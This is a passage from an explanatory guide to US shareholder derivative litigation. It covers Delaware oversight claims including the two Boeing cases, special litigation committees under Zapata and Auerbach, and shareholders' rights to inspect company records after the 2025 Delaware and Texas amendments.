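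The first Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. In September 2021, Zurn allowed most of the shareholders' suit to proceed on both forms of the claim. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the complaint accused the board of having no means of overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and then ignoring red flags until the second, in March 2019. Those red flags included press coverage of the first crash, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021).

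The case settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and a set of reforms. Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety, required regular safety reports to the board, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

### The door plug case

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at a Boeing factory had removed four bolts from the panel to fix faulty rivets nearby, and nobody had put them back. The workers had not recorded the removal, and no one had inspected the panel before the plane left the factory. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, some of them at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that had built the fuselage.

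Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers, including ten of the board's twelve members. The suit tested whether a company that has failed once and promised to reform should face stiffer liability when it fails again. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand directors' liability.

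The funds had obtained the board's records before filing their complaint, but the records mostly helped the defendants. They showed that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that the safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The complaint devoted 95 pages to reports the directors had received, and the funds argued that nearly every update about manufacturing risk was a red flag. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. She was concerned that the funds' theory would turn thorough reporting, which the law is meant to encourage, into evidence of disloyalty.

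She also examined the individual warnings. The board knew that its workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic and that suppliers' defects were causing extra repairs, but she considered these business risks. Other reports described debris left inside planes, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against staff who certified aircraft for the FAA. The funds did not plead that any of these problems contributed to the accident, and a red flag must point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.

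Boeing's annual compliance reports to the board for 2022 and 2023 disclosed that the company had received investigation letters and notices from the FAA. The funds argued that these should have alerted the board that workers were not recording when they removed parts, as happened with the door plug. But the funds did not plead that the directors knew what the notices were about, so Zurn could not infer that the directors had ignored the problem.

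The funds had better evidence about "stamping", in which workers certify a manufacturing step as complete. The board had been told that the rate of improper stamping was steady from 2021 to 2023 and that efforts to reduce it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But the same reports described new training, clearer instructions and an investigation into the causes. Zurn concluded that managers were working on the problem and that the directors had no clear reason to step in. So a board can hear for three years that a safety problem is not improving and still act in good faith if it also hears what managers are doing about it.

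The two Boeing cases therefore differed mainly in what the board had done before the accident. In the first, the shareholders could plausibly allege that the board had no system for overseeing safety. By the second, the board had the system that those shareholders had won in their settlement, and the directors could cite it in their defense.

The funds also relied on an order from a federal court in Virginia, which had allowed related claims that Boeing's directors misled investors about safety. They argued that directors who might be liable there could not impartially consider a suit in Delaware. Zurn disagreed, because misleading investors about oversight is different from failing to oversee, and the federal order did not explain why the allegations of intent were sufficient.

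Lawyers differ over how much the ruling changed. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as narrowing the law. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, think it reaffirmed that bad faith is hard to plead. The second reading seems closer to the opinion, which relies heavily on earlier decisions. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that several oversight claims survived in the two years after *Marchand*. It adds that since 2023 the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against the directors of several companies but allowed others alleging that specific red flags were ignored.

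A pending suit against UnitedHealth's directors may test that distinction. Shareholders allege that the company, which owns the largest American health insurer, shut down an internal audit program that had found problems in its billing of Medicare, the federal health program for older people (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026, *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses*). UnitedHealth declined to comment. Proof that directors knew why the program closed would be stronger evidence of bad faith than the Boeing funds had.

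### Bad business decisions and broken laws

Delaware judges distinguish between directors who misjudge a business risk and directors who knowingly let the company break the law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, reasoning that a court can hardly tell in hindsight whether directors evaluated a risk properly. In a 2022 case over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, the court noted that no Delaware decision had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though the judge could imagine an extreme case in which that might happen.

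Directors have no such latitude to break the law. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), shareholders alleged that a coal company's chief executive had knowingly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs and that he dominated the board. The court found it conceivable that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. The funds suing Boeing similarly argued that its production targets were too high to meet safely. Zurn rejected the argument because the funds did not claim that the targets broke any law, and because Boeing had postponed them several times when problems arose.

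In the trucking example, shareholders would have no oversight claim if the managers had neglected customer service until most customers left. They might have a claim over violations of the limits on drivers' hours, because those limits are law. But the same problem can often be described as either a business risk or a legal violation. Boeing's inexperienced workforce was a business risk, and inexperienced workers then closed a door plug without the records that regulators required. Directors are unlikely to be liable for the missing records merely because they knew the workforce was inexperienced.

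Because of this distinction, shareholders would have almost no chance with an oversight claim if their company gradually abandoned the customers, products or standards they care about without breaking any law. They could still vote against the directors or sell their shares.

### Officers

Officers often know about a problem long before the board does. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers owe a duty of oversight too. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Officers' duty generally covers the part of the business they run, although they may have to report a serious enough warning from elsewhere. Like directors, they are liable only for bad faith. Rostocki (2026) describes Delaware law as recognizing the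 duty for both directors and officers.

In March 2023, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings. It held that the business judgment rule also covers how a board chooses to respond to warnings.

A claim against an officer also belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring one must still show that the board could not impartially consider a demand to sue. In the second Boeing case, the funds sued thirteen officers on the same theory as the directors. Zurn found that the board could consider a demand impartially, so she dismissed the claims against the officers as well, without deciding whether any of them had acted in bad faith. Shareholders may therefore be unable to sue an officer who clearly knew about a problem if the directors did not. The board cannot block these claims once a company is bankrupt and a trustee controls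 them, as happened at Teligent, a pharmaceutical company. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a September 2025 ruling that allowed oversight claims against Teligent's directors and officers to proceed.

### The suit against Alphabet's board

Shareholders have also begun to bring this kind of claim over artificial intelligence. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on November 12 that a derivative suit in a California federal court accuses the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of ignoring red flags about how the company trains its AI models. The complaint alleges that Alphabet is misleading the public and unlawfully using creative works, images and voiceprints as training material, and that this has led to a costly wave of lawsuits over copyright and biometric information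 (data that can identify a person, such as voiceprints). These are only allegations, and the case is at its earliest stage.

The suit has one advantage over the second Boeing case, because it accuses the company of breaking the law rather than of running a risky business. Lawsuits over AI training are also so well publicized that Alphabet's directors could hardly claim not to know about them. But a lawsuit against a company does not prove that it broke the law, and under Zurn's opinion, directors do not act in bad faith if they honestly believed that the company was acting lawfully. If Alphabet's lawyers advised the board that the training was legal, the shareholder would need specific facts showing that the directors did not believe that advice.

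## Can a company end a shareholder's suit through a committee of its own directors?

In Delaware it can, even after a judge has ruled that the board is too conflicted to decide whether to sue. The board appoints a special litigation committee of independent directors, which investigates the derivative suit and can ask the court to end it. The Delaware Supreme Court approved this procedure in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), and the Court of Chancery noted that the committee could have a single member in *Kaplan v. Wyatt* (1984). A shareholder who has spent a year or more proving that demand on the board was futile can still lose control of her case to directors chosen by that board.

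### Why a conflicted board can still act

The shareholder in *Zapata* alleged that the company's directors had let themselves use their stock options earlier than planned, which lowered their taxes and cost the company a tax deduction of about the same size. The board later appointed a committee of two new directors, who decided that the suit should end. The Court of Chancery refused to let them end it, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that a conflict of interest disqualifies particular directors but doesn't remove the board's power over the company's lawsuits, which Delaware's corporate code allows the board to delegate to a committee.

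When five of the nine directors in the warehouse example are conflicted, the shareholder can sue Adams without a demand. The full board could then give its authority over the suit to a committee of Green, Hall and Irwin, who joined after the purchase. It could also elect two outsiders as directors and appoint them to the committee.

Boards usually form special litigation committees after a judge has refused to dismiss the suit. When shareholders objected in a 2008 case about the company infoUSA that this was too late, the judge answered that a finding that demand is futile is why a board has to act through a committee. A board that receives a demand may also appoint a committee to review it. If that committee is independent, the business judgment rule protects its refusal to sue, but a special litigation committee does not get the rule's presumption.

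Forming a special litigation committee also has drawbacks for the company. The Weinberg Center for Corporate Governance's *Zapata and Special Litigation Committees* (2024), a set of slides by lawyers for both sides, notes that a committee prolongs the case and needs its own lawyers and experts. The board gives up control, because the committee may decide the suit should go ahead.

### From appointment to motion

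Seitz (2022), in *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C.*, described one committee's work from start to finish. El Pollo Loco, a chain of grilled chicken restaurants, had raised its prices, and in May 2015 a company analyst told the board that this had reduced sales. Two days later, on a call with investors, managers blamed the drop on other causes. On May 19, three executives and the company's controlling shareholder, the investment firm Trimaran Pollo Partners, sold about 6 million shares for $130 million, or $21.85 a share. After the company reported weak results in August, the stock fell to $14.56.

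Kevin Diep, a shareholder, sued for insider trading in 2016. The Court of Chancery excused demand because five of the nine directors were conflicted, and allowed the claim to proceed. The board then gave sole authority over the suit to a committee of three directors who had joined after the share sale. Each received $4,000 a month and agreed to give up the money if the court found that it compromised their independence.

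The next step is a stay, an order that pauses the lawsuit while the committee investigates. Judges normally grant one. In *Biondi v. Scrushy* (2003), however, the court called it an "easy call" to refuse, because the committee's chairman had publicly announced that a report vindicated the defendant when the investigation had barely begun. The court also let the shareholder continue in a 1996 case about the food company TLC Beatrice. The board there had waited 18 months to form its committee, and the shareholder was already in the middle of discovery.

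El Pollo Loco's committee hired its own lawyers, reviewed more than 249,000 documents, and interviewed every potential defendant. It met sixteen times and finished a 377-page report in February 2019. The report covered the strength of the claims, what the suit would cost, how much it would distract managers, and how it might hurt the company's reputation. The committee concluded that the suit should end and asked the court to dismiss it.

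The shareholder can contest that motion but usually gets only limited discovery, about the committee rather than the alleged wrongdoing. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers who contributed to the Weinberg Center's slides, the committee has every document and access to the witnesses, while the shareholder has neither. They suggest that committees share their documents and transcribe their interviews, which are often recorded only in lawyers' summaries. El Pollo Loco's committee did invite Diep's lawyers to join its investigation, but they did not cooperate.

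### What the company has to prove

*Zapata* set a two-step test. First, the company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. If there is a real dispute about a fact that matters to any of these points, the suit continues. In the second step, which is optional, the judge uses her own business judgment to decide whether ending the suit is best for the company.

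The justices put the burden on the company because committee members judge fellow directors, often the ones who appointed them. They worried that members might think "there but for the grace of God go I" and be lenient without realizing it.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because at the first step the court does not decide whether the defendants did anything wrong. Before the share sale, El Pollo Loco's chief executive had emailed the board's chairman, Michael Maselli, a survey showing that customers thought the food was worse value than before, and asked him to "keep this between us". Maselli was also a managing partner of the investment firm that sold most of the shares. He told the committee that he had taken the email to mean that the data were too preliminary to circulate, and the committee believed him. A judge at trial might not have believed him, but on the committee's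 motion the court had to decide only whether the committee had a reasonable basis for its view. The court found that it did, and the Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal.

By then every defendant except the investment firm had settled, for a total of $625,000. The three executives had sold $12.2 million of stock, but that figure is their proceeds, not their profit, so comparing it with the settlement exaggerates how little they paid. They settled while the committee's motion to end the case was pending, so Diep was bargaining over claims he might soon lose altogether.

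The second step is for cases in which a committee does everything properly but the result still seems wrong. The judge may consider the law and public policy as well as the company's interests. Suppose a careful, independent committee finds that Adams cheated the company out of $2 million but recommends dropping the suit because a trial would embarrass the board. The committee might pass the first step, but the judge could still refuse to dismiss the suit.

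In practice, the second step adds less protection than this suggests. In *Diep*, the trial judge asked only whether an independent decision maker could reasonably accept the committee's recommendation. Under that standard, a judge may approve a dismissal she would not have chosen herself. Other judges skip the second step.

### New York's narrower review

New York settled the question two years before *Zapata*, in a case about General Telephone & Electronics. An internal investigation had found that the company paid perhaps more than $11 million in bribes and kickbacks, and that some directors were personally involved. A shareholder sued, and the board appointed three new directors to a committee, which recommended ending the case. New York's highest court dismissed the suit in *Auerbach v Bennett* (Jones, 1979), ruling that judges may examine whether a committee was independent and investigated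 properly but may not review its decision.

He drew the line according to what judges are good at. They have long experience with gathering evidence, so they can tell whether an investigation was a sham, but they are not well placed to weigh a possible recovery against publicity, cost and lost management time. On this view, a judge who applied *Zapata*'s second step would be doing the directors' job. In the Adams example, a New York judge could let the suit continue only if she found something wrong with the committee or its methods.

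Chief Judge Cooke dissented because the shareholder could not obtain any evidence before losing. Only the defendants and the committee knew what had happened in the investigation. The majority faulted the shareholder for not identifying what he wanted to learn, which Cooke called a "Catch-22" because the shareholder needed disclosure to know what to ask for. The shareholder's position was unusually weak, though. The original plaintiff had submitted no evidence against the motion and did not appeal, and another shareholder's executor stepped in only at the appeal stage.

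*Auerbach* remains the law in New York. Pensabene (2024), in *Defending a Co-op Against Derivative Claims*, notes that courts there also apply it to housing co-operatives, where residents own shares in the company that owns their building.

### Who is independent enough to judge a colleague?

When a court considers demand futility, it presumes that directors are independent, but the company has to prove that committee members are. A friendship that does not matter for futility may therefore matter on a committee. Foster, who belongs to Adams's golf club, does not count toward futility, but the board would be wiser to leave him off the committee.

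The leading example is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Shareholders accused Larry Ellison, the software company's founder, and other insiders of selling stock in early 2001 when they knew Oracle would miss its earnings forecast. The committee, two Stanford University professors who had joined the board after the sales, recommended ending the suit.

One of the defendants was also a Stanford professor, and others had given money to the university or were possible donors. The committee's report left out several of these ties. Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, denied the motion. He asked whether the ties would be on the two committee members' minds in a way that created an unacceptable risk of bias, and he thought anyone who worked at the university would find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of insider trading. No defendant controlled either committee member,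 and Strine did not conclude that they had acted dishonestly.

The shareholders still lost. After discovery, Strine ruled in 2004 that their evidence was too weak for a trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2005. The committee had also favored ending the suit, but its members had not been independent enough for a judge to rely on their recommendation.

Judges have accepted fairly close ties since then. In *Diep*, Dean Kehler, the managing member of a defendant firm, had recruited two of the committee's members to the board. One of them, Carol Lynton, had dined with Kehler and his wife about twenty times since the 1980s. The other, William Floyd, testified that Kehler told him during recruitment that the company did nothing illegal or unethical but that the "optics" of the share sale were bad. The trial judge called Lynton's independence a closer question than Floyd's but found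 both members independent. The Supreme Court agreed, noting that the members had fully disclosed their ties, had not been involved in the share sale, and had used lawyers with no connection to the company.

Justice Valihura dissented for a different reason. Lynton and Floyd had been on the board when El Pollo Loco joined a motion to dismiss Diep's complaint, and the brief argued that the share sale was not suspicious. She thought directors who had authorized those arguments might have prejudged the case. The majority found no evidence that either had approved the motion. In *London v. Tyrrell* (2010), by contrast, the committee's members had earlier attacked the valuations on which the shareholders' claims depended, and the court refused to end the suit.

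*Zapata* requires the company to prove its committee's independence without the help of any presumption. That could change if judges applied the heightened presumption for directors of listed companies to special litigation committees, as Will applied it to demand futility in *Ayers*. A board's own finding that a director met stock exchange independence rules would then help the company meet that burden.

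### A committee of one

In 2019, Baker Hughes, an oil services company, appointed a committee with only one member. Its majority shareholder, General Electric (GE), was short of cash in 2018 and wanted to sell some of its stake earlier than an agreement between the companies allowed. In return for permission, GE agreed to change the contracts under which it supplied Baker Hughes with turbines and other products. Baker Hughes also bought back $1.5 billion of its own shares from GE. Shareholders alleged that GE had used its control to obtain unfair terms. Under one change, Baker Hughes would pay 10 to 25 percent above cost for certain turbines it had previously bought at cost.

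After the Court of Chancery excused demand, the board appointed Gregory Ebel, who had no ties to GE and had joined the board at most seven months after the deal was announced. He and his advisers spent nine months and more than 6,300 hours investigating, reviewed over 110,000 documents and interviewed 22 witnesses. In a 320-page report, he concluded that a court would probably find the deal fair.

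The shareholders received 12,190 pages of documents and questioned Ebel and two of his financial advisers under oath. They found that Ebel had exchanged messages during the investigation with Lorenzo Simonelli, the chief executive and a defendant. In one, Ebel told him about a "good interview" with a Baker Hughes manager. Ebel testified that he had meant only that the interview had been completed despite Italy's pandemic lockdown. In another, he thanked Simonelli for wine, which Simonelli had sent to every director for an online social event.

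Will (2023) ended the suit in *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation*. She thought some of the messages should not have been sent and one committee member was not ideal, but she considered the shareholders' objections "strong in number but weak in substance". She held that a committee need not calculate what a claim is worth before dropping it, and she declined to take *Zapata*'s second step. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in February 2024.

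The plaintiffs' lawyers in the Weinberg Center's slides criticize the ruling, arguing that a single genuine dispute about the committee's independence or diligence should defeat the motion, and that Ebel's messages and his failure to collect other people's texts were enough to raise one. Will heard Ebel testify and be cross-examined before she decided to believe him, so his account received more scrutiny than a written report alone would have. But the shareholders could not question Simonelli, the person under investigation, in the same way.

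### Do committees always clear their colleagues?

*The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (2009), by the law professor Minor Myers, found that committees pursued or settled claims in roughly 40 percent of the cases studied. This is strong evidence against critics' claim that the committees nearly always recommend dismissal. It is weaker evidence that they are tough on their colleagues, because a settlement for a small fraction of the loss counts as much as a lawsuit.

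Oracle again provides the best-known example of a committee that let a suit proceed. In 2016, the company bought NetSuite, another software business, for about $9.3 billion. Ellison owned more than a quarter of Oracle and an even larger share of NetSuite, and shareholders alleged that Oracle had overpaid to benefit him. After the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the suit, Oracle's board formed a committee, which decided in 2019 that the shareholders' lawyers should pursue the claims.

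The case went to trial in 2022, and the defendants won the following year. The court found that Ellison had stayed out of the negotiations and had not controlled the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in January 2025. A committee's refusal to end a suit therefore shows only that the claims deserved a hearing. The company may still pay for years of litigation and recover nothing.

Directors can also disagree about a suit that a committee has already brought. A committee of the board of WeWork, an office-rental company, sued its main investor, SoftBank, for abandoning a promise to buy $3 billion of WeWork shares. According to Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board*, SoftBank then gained control of WeWork, and a new committee appointed by the board told managers to have the suit dismissed. This was not a shareholder's derivative suit, so *Zapata* did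 not strictly apply, but the court used a similar test. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, reports that the second committee could not drop the case.

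## How can a shareholder find out what went wrong?

A shareholder usually finds out by demanding the company's records before she sues. A derivative complaint must give specific facts about each director, and the shareholder has to find them before discovery begins. In the warehouse example, her case depended on a single email, which showed that Evans had seen the appraisal. Evans would not volunteer that email, and nothing in the annual report would lead the shareholder to it.

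Section 220 of Delaware's corporate code gives shareholders the right to inspect certain company books and records. The section dates from 1967, but judges had recognized the right earlier, reasoning that a part owner may find out how his agents are running the company. Since the 1990s, the Delaware Supreme Court has urged shareholders to use this right, one of the "tools at hand", before they file derivative suits. When the court affirmed the dismissal of the suit against Martha Stewart in 2004, it pointed out that the plaintiff had never asked for records.

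### Making a demand

A shareholder starts by sending the company a written demand under oath that describes what she wants to inspect and why. If a broker holds the shares for her, she must attach proof that she owns them. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. A magistrate, a judicial officer whose rulings a judge can review, often hears the case first.

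Judges enforce these formalities strictly. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes a November 2025 case in which shareholders of FloSports, a sports streaming company, lost because their oath was defective and they did not wait the full five days.

Her purpose must be reasonably related to her interest as a shareholder, such as valuing her shares or investigating possible mismanagement or a director's independence. She cannot demand records merely because she disagrees with a business decision, for example because she thinks the company is neglecting its old customers.

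### A credible basis to suspect wrongdoing

A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some evidence of it. In *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund*, Traynor (2020) explained that the shareholder must show a "credible basis" from which a judge could infer possible wrongdoing, using documents, testimony or even logic. He called this the lowest possible burden of proof. The shareholder does not have to show that wrongdoing probably occurred, but suspicion alone is not enough, because the court does not want shareholders searching a company's files hoping to find something.

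AmerisourceBergen was one of the country's largest distributors of opioids. In 2007, the federal Drug Enforcement Administration suspended its Orlando distribution center's license, partly because the company had failed to flag pharmacies with suspicious orders. Two congressional investigations later faulted its reporting, and the attorneys general of 41 states subpoenaed or sued it. Two funds for workers and retirees demanded board records going back to 2010, and the company refused to produce any.

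The company argued that the funds had to state what they would do with the records and show wrongdoing they could successfully sue over. It said they could not show such wrongdoing because its charter had an exculpation clause and the claims were too old. The Supreme Court rejected both requirements. The second would have blocked many legitimate requests, because shareholders often need the records to tell whether they have found carelessness or bad faith. The court left an exception for shareholders who want records only to bring a lawsuit that plainly cannot proceed, for example because they lack standing.

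The justices disagreed in 2026 about what evidence can establish a credible basis. A Rhode Island pension fund suspected that directors of Paramount Global, a media company controlled by Shari Redstone, had skewed the negotiations to sell it. At trial, the fund relied on 47 news reports, some published after it had sent its demand. A magistrate rejected them as unreliable hearsay, but a Chancery judge accepted them. On March 25, the Supreme Court affirmed the judge's decision 3–2, and Traynor again wrote the majority opinion (Reynolds 2026, *Delaware Justices Divide Over Issue of Post-Demand News Stories*).

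Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026) says that a shareholder must still generally rely on what she knew when she made the demand. The dissenters wanted to ban all later evidence. According to Skadden's *Hindsight Is 2020* (2026), they thought a ban would discourage shareholders from rushing to court without a concrete basis. They also worried that arguments over which new evidence mattered would complicate a proceeding that is supposed to be quick.

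A magistrate soon accepted a New York Times article as evidence in another Paramount case. InvestmentNews' *Chicago pension funds win Delaware order over Paramount-Skydance merger files* reports that Redstone told the Times she felt boxed in by possible shareholder lawsuits and wanted out. The court thought this might have made the deal's promise to cover her against such claims especially valuable to her.

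### What the company must hand over

Before 2025, a shareholder with a credible basis could see the records that a judge found "necessary and essential" to her purpose. These were usually formal board materials, such as minutes and presentations. Informal materials like emails were the exception, as Morris James (2026) notes, but judges ordered companies to produce them when the formal records left important gaps.

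SB 21, the March 2025 law that also created the safe harbors for conflicted deals, reduced that discretion. Under the Delaware Code, "books and records" now means:

- the charter and the bylaws
- shareholder minutes, communications to shareholders generally and annual financial statements, all for the past three years
- "minutes of any meeting of the board of directors" or its committees, and records of their actions
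- "materials provided to the board of directors" or its committees "in connection with actions taken"
- agreements that give particular shareholders contractual rights over how the company is run
- directors' and officers' independence questionnaires

The words "actions taken" could make oversight claims harder to investigate. Suppose managers gave the trucking company's board a report on drivers' hours and the board did nothing. The company could argue that shareholders have no right to see the report because it was not connected with any action, though they could still see the minutes.

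If a company has no minutes or annual financial statements, or if a listed company has no independence questionnaires, a court can order it to produce the "functional equivalent" of the missing records, but only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires.

For any other record, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential to her purpose. Evidence is clear and convincing if it makes something highly probable and leaves no serious doubt. A shareholder can therefore have ample grounds to investigate but still fall far short of the standard for obtaining an email.

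The company may black out passages unrelated to her purpose and restrict how she uses or shares the records. Before the amendments, the Delaware Supreme Court had held in *Tiger v. Boast Apparel* that the records were not presumed confidential, according to Delaware Lawyer (2020). Restrictions on sharing matter most to a shareholder who wants to persuade other shareholders to vote out the directors.

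The company may also require her to agree that everything it produces counts as part of any complaint she later files on the subject. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss can then read the documents that help the directors as well as the ones she quotes. This can hurt a plaintiff's case, as the Boeing door plug case suggests.

### The first rulings under the new law

A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* covers a case brought by Robert Moran, the largest outside shareholder of Unation, an events company. Moran was its chief executive until April 2025, but he alleged that the chairman had denied even him detailed financial statements. Unation never hired a Delaware lawyer to defend the case, so the magistrate accepted Moran's allegations as true.

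In *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025) awarded Moran nearly everything he asked for and defined several of the new terms. A demand is specific enough if the company can understand why the shareholder wants to inspect its records and what to look for. A document is a functional equivalent if it conveys substantially the same information as the missing one and lets a reader draw substantially the same conclusions. Under that test, Unation's tax returns, its table of who owned its shares, and the documents supporting its valuations could together replace annual financial statements.

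Wright held that a shareholder has a compelling need for a record if it is pivotal to her purpose and she cannot get the information elsewhere. Wright doubted that this test added anything to the requirement of clear and convincing proof. These definitions favor shareholders, but Unation was not there to contest them.

Later cases have mostly gone worse for shareholders. In *Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026), a shareholder had filed his main lawsuit before the inspection case was over, and the magistrate held that he no longer had a reason to inspect. She also refused his requests for bank statements, invoices and records of related-party transactions, which were not on the list. But shareholders can sometimes get records that are not on the list. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2026) describes a ruling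 that identified additional documents for a shareholder who wanted to value shares.

Mitchell (2026) applied the new standard in a fully contested case, *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo had agreed to buy Dayforce, a payroll software company, for about $12.3 billion. Before the shareholder vote, Dayforce announced that none of its executives had discussed future jobs with Thoma Bravo before signing the deal. But the day after the deal became public, Dayforce's founder and chief executive, David Ossip, had posted "This will continue to be fun!!" He also told the press, "I'm going nowhere." If the buyer had promised Ossip a job, he might have accepted a lower price, so three shareholders demanded records.

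Mitchell found a credible basis to investigate but refused to order Dayforce to produce emails about Ossip's future role, reasoning that its formal records and public statements were enough. The shareholders also wanted notes or emails from closed board sessions, because Dayforce had no separate minutes for some of them. For that request, they relied on an earlier case in which Vice Chancellor Will ordered Whole Earth Brands to produce informal materials about meetings that its minutes did not cover. The shareholder who won that order later brought *Dodiya v. Franklin*.

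Mitchell held that the older cases could not override the new burden of proof, and that missing minutes did not prove any other record existed. The shareholders won access only to the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings. The ruling was a magistrate's report, so either side could ask a judge to review it.

Under this approach, a shareholder must show that a particular email is essential before she has seen it, even though only the company knows whether it exists. This resembles the "Catch-22" that Chief Judge Cooke complained about in *Auerbach*. The approach may also give boards a reason to keep thin minutes. Dayforce had minutes showing that the directors went into closed session, so Mitchell treated the request as one for extra records, which requires clear and convincing proof. If Dayforce had kept no minutes, the shareholders could have asked for substitutes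 under the easier standard.

### Texas

In 2025, the Texas Legislature excluded emails, text messages and social media from the records shareholders can inspect, unless the particular message "effectuates an action by the corporation". An email in which a director formally consents to a purchase might qualify, but one explaining why he did so probably would not. Winstead's *Texas Codifies Business Judgment Rule and Reforms Derivative Actions* notes that the shareholder has to prove a message meets this test before she sees it.

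In Texas, a listed company, or another that opts in, can refuse a shareholder's demand to inspect its records if it reasonably determines that the demand is connected with a derivative suit she has brought or is expected to bring. The law treats such a demand as having no proper purpose. Delaware judges, by contrast, encourage shareholders to inspect records when they plan to sue. A Texas shareholder can still ask a court to order the inspection, or seek discovery during her lawsuit. But she needs details early, because Texas also requires her to plead fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law with particularity.

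The table applies both laws to the warehouse purchase, assuming that a Texas shareholder is not expected to sue.

| Record | Delaware | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the vote | Yes | Yes |
| Slides the board saw before voting | Yes | Yes |
| Independence questionnaires, which might reveal Diaz's job | Yes | Probably |
| The appraisal that Baker hid from the board | Only with clear and convincing proof | Probably |
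| Evans's email about his vote | Only with clear and convincing proof | No |

Texas may be more generous with the appraisal because its law covers written records generally, including those the board never saw.

### Are the limits justified?

Supporters of the limits argue that inspection had become an expensive dispute in itself. Winstead describes the Texas law as an attempt to stop the use of records requests as a litigation tactic. Wright's opinion links the Delaware amendments to a 2022 article by Hamermesh and colleagues, who blamed companies for "trench warfare" against legitimate demands. A fixed list gives the two sides less to argue over, which can benefit shareholders too. Dayforce produced 54 documents before anyone went to court, although the rest of the dispute took seven months to resolve.

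Others worry about fishing expeditions, in which shareholders demand records without a real reason to suspect wrongdoing. Saltarelli (2026) doubts that the *Paramount* ruling will encourage them, because shareholders must now describe their purpose with particularity. The credible-basis test was already meant to screen out such requests, so this concern does not explain why a shareholder who passes that test should also need clear and convincing proof to read an email.

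The main argument against the limits is that people seldom record wrongdoing in the minutes. Dayforce's shareholders argued that minutes with only "bland references" to important events could not satisfy their inspection rights. The email in which El Pollo Loco's chief executive asked the chairman to "keep this between us" would not be on Delaware's list. Traynor reasoned in *AmerisourceBergen* that a well-founded investigation serves all shareholders, which suggests that refusing one also does harm.

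The listed records are good evidence of what managers told directors, so the limits matter less when the question is what directors knew. They matter more when wrongdoing took place in private or managers kept problems from the board. If a company drifts from its owners' interests without the board discussing it, the evidence will mostly be in its managers' messages or its AI agents' logs.

### Other sources

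A shareholder also needs outside evidence to show a credible basis. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Use of Post-Demand Evidence in Section 220 Actions* describes how courts can consider news reports and securities filings, which are free to read. The discrepancies in the Dayforce case came partly from comparing the company's disclosure with its chief executive's public statements. In the warehouse example, the shareholder could look up the deed in the county's land records and learn that Adams was the seller.

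Regulators can compel evidence that shareholders cannot. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders relied on congressional reports and lawsuits by attorneys general, who can subpoena a company's documents. But those investigations came after years of harm, and a $2 million overpayment for a warehouse might never interest a regulator or a reporter.

Insiders may learn what went wrong before shareholders do. Moran had run Unation, and the press reports about Paramount drew on confidential sources close to the negotiations. A shareholder who got a copy of Evans's email from an employee would not have to prove that she needed it.

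Directors have a broader inspection right than shareholders. A Delaware director can examine company records beyond the statutory list for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. Green, who joined the board after the purchase, could therefore ask for Baker's appraisal and Evans's email without showing that they were essential.

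## Who owns enough to sue, and does suing pay?

In most American companies a single share is enough to bring a derivative suit, but suing almost never pays the shareholder who does it, because any recovery goes to the company. In the warehouse example, winning in full was worth only $200 to her. In a large listed company the sums are smaller still. A person with 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares would gain about $20 if the airline recovered $100 million:

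$100 million × (100 ÷ 491 million) ≈ $20.37

Nobody litigates for years to earn $20. Most derivative suits therefore depend on lawyers who expect to be paid out of the result.

### How the lawyers get paid

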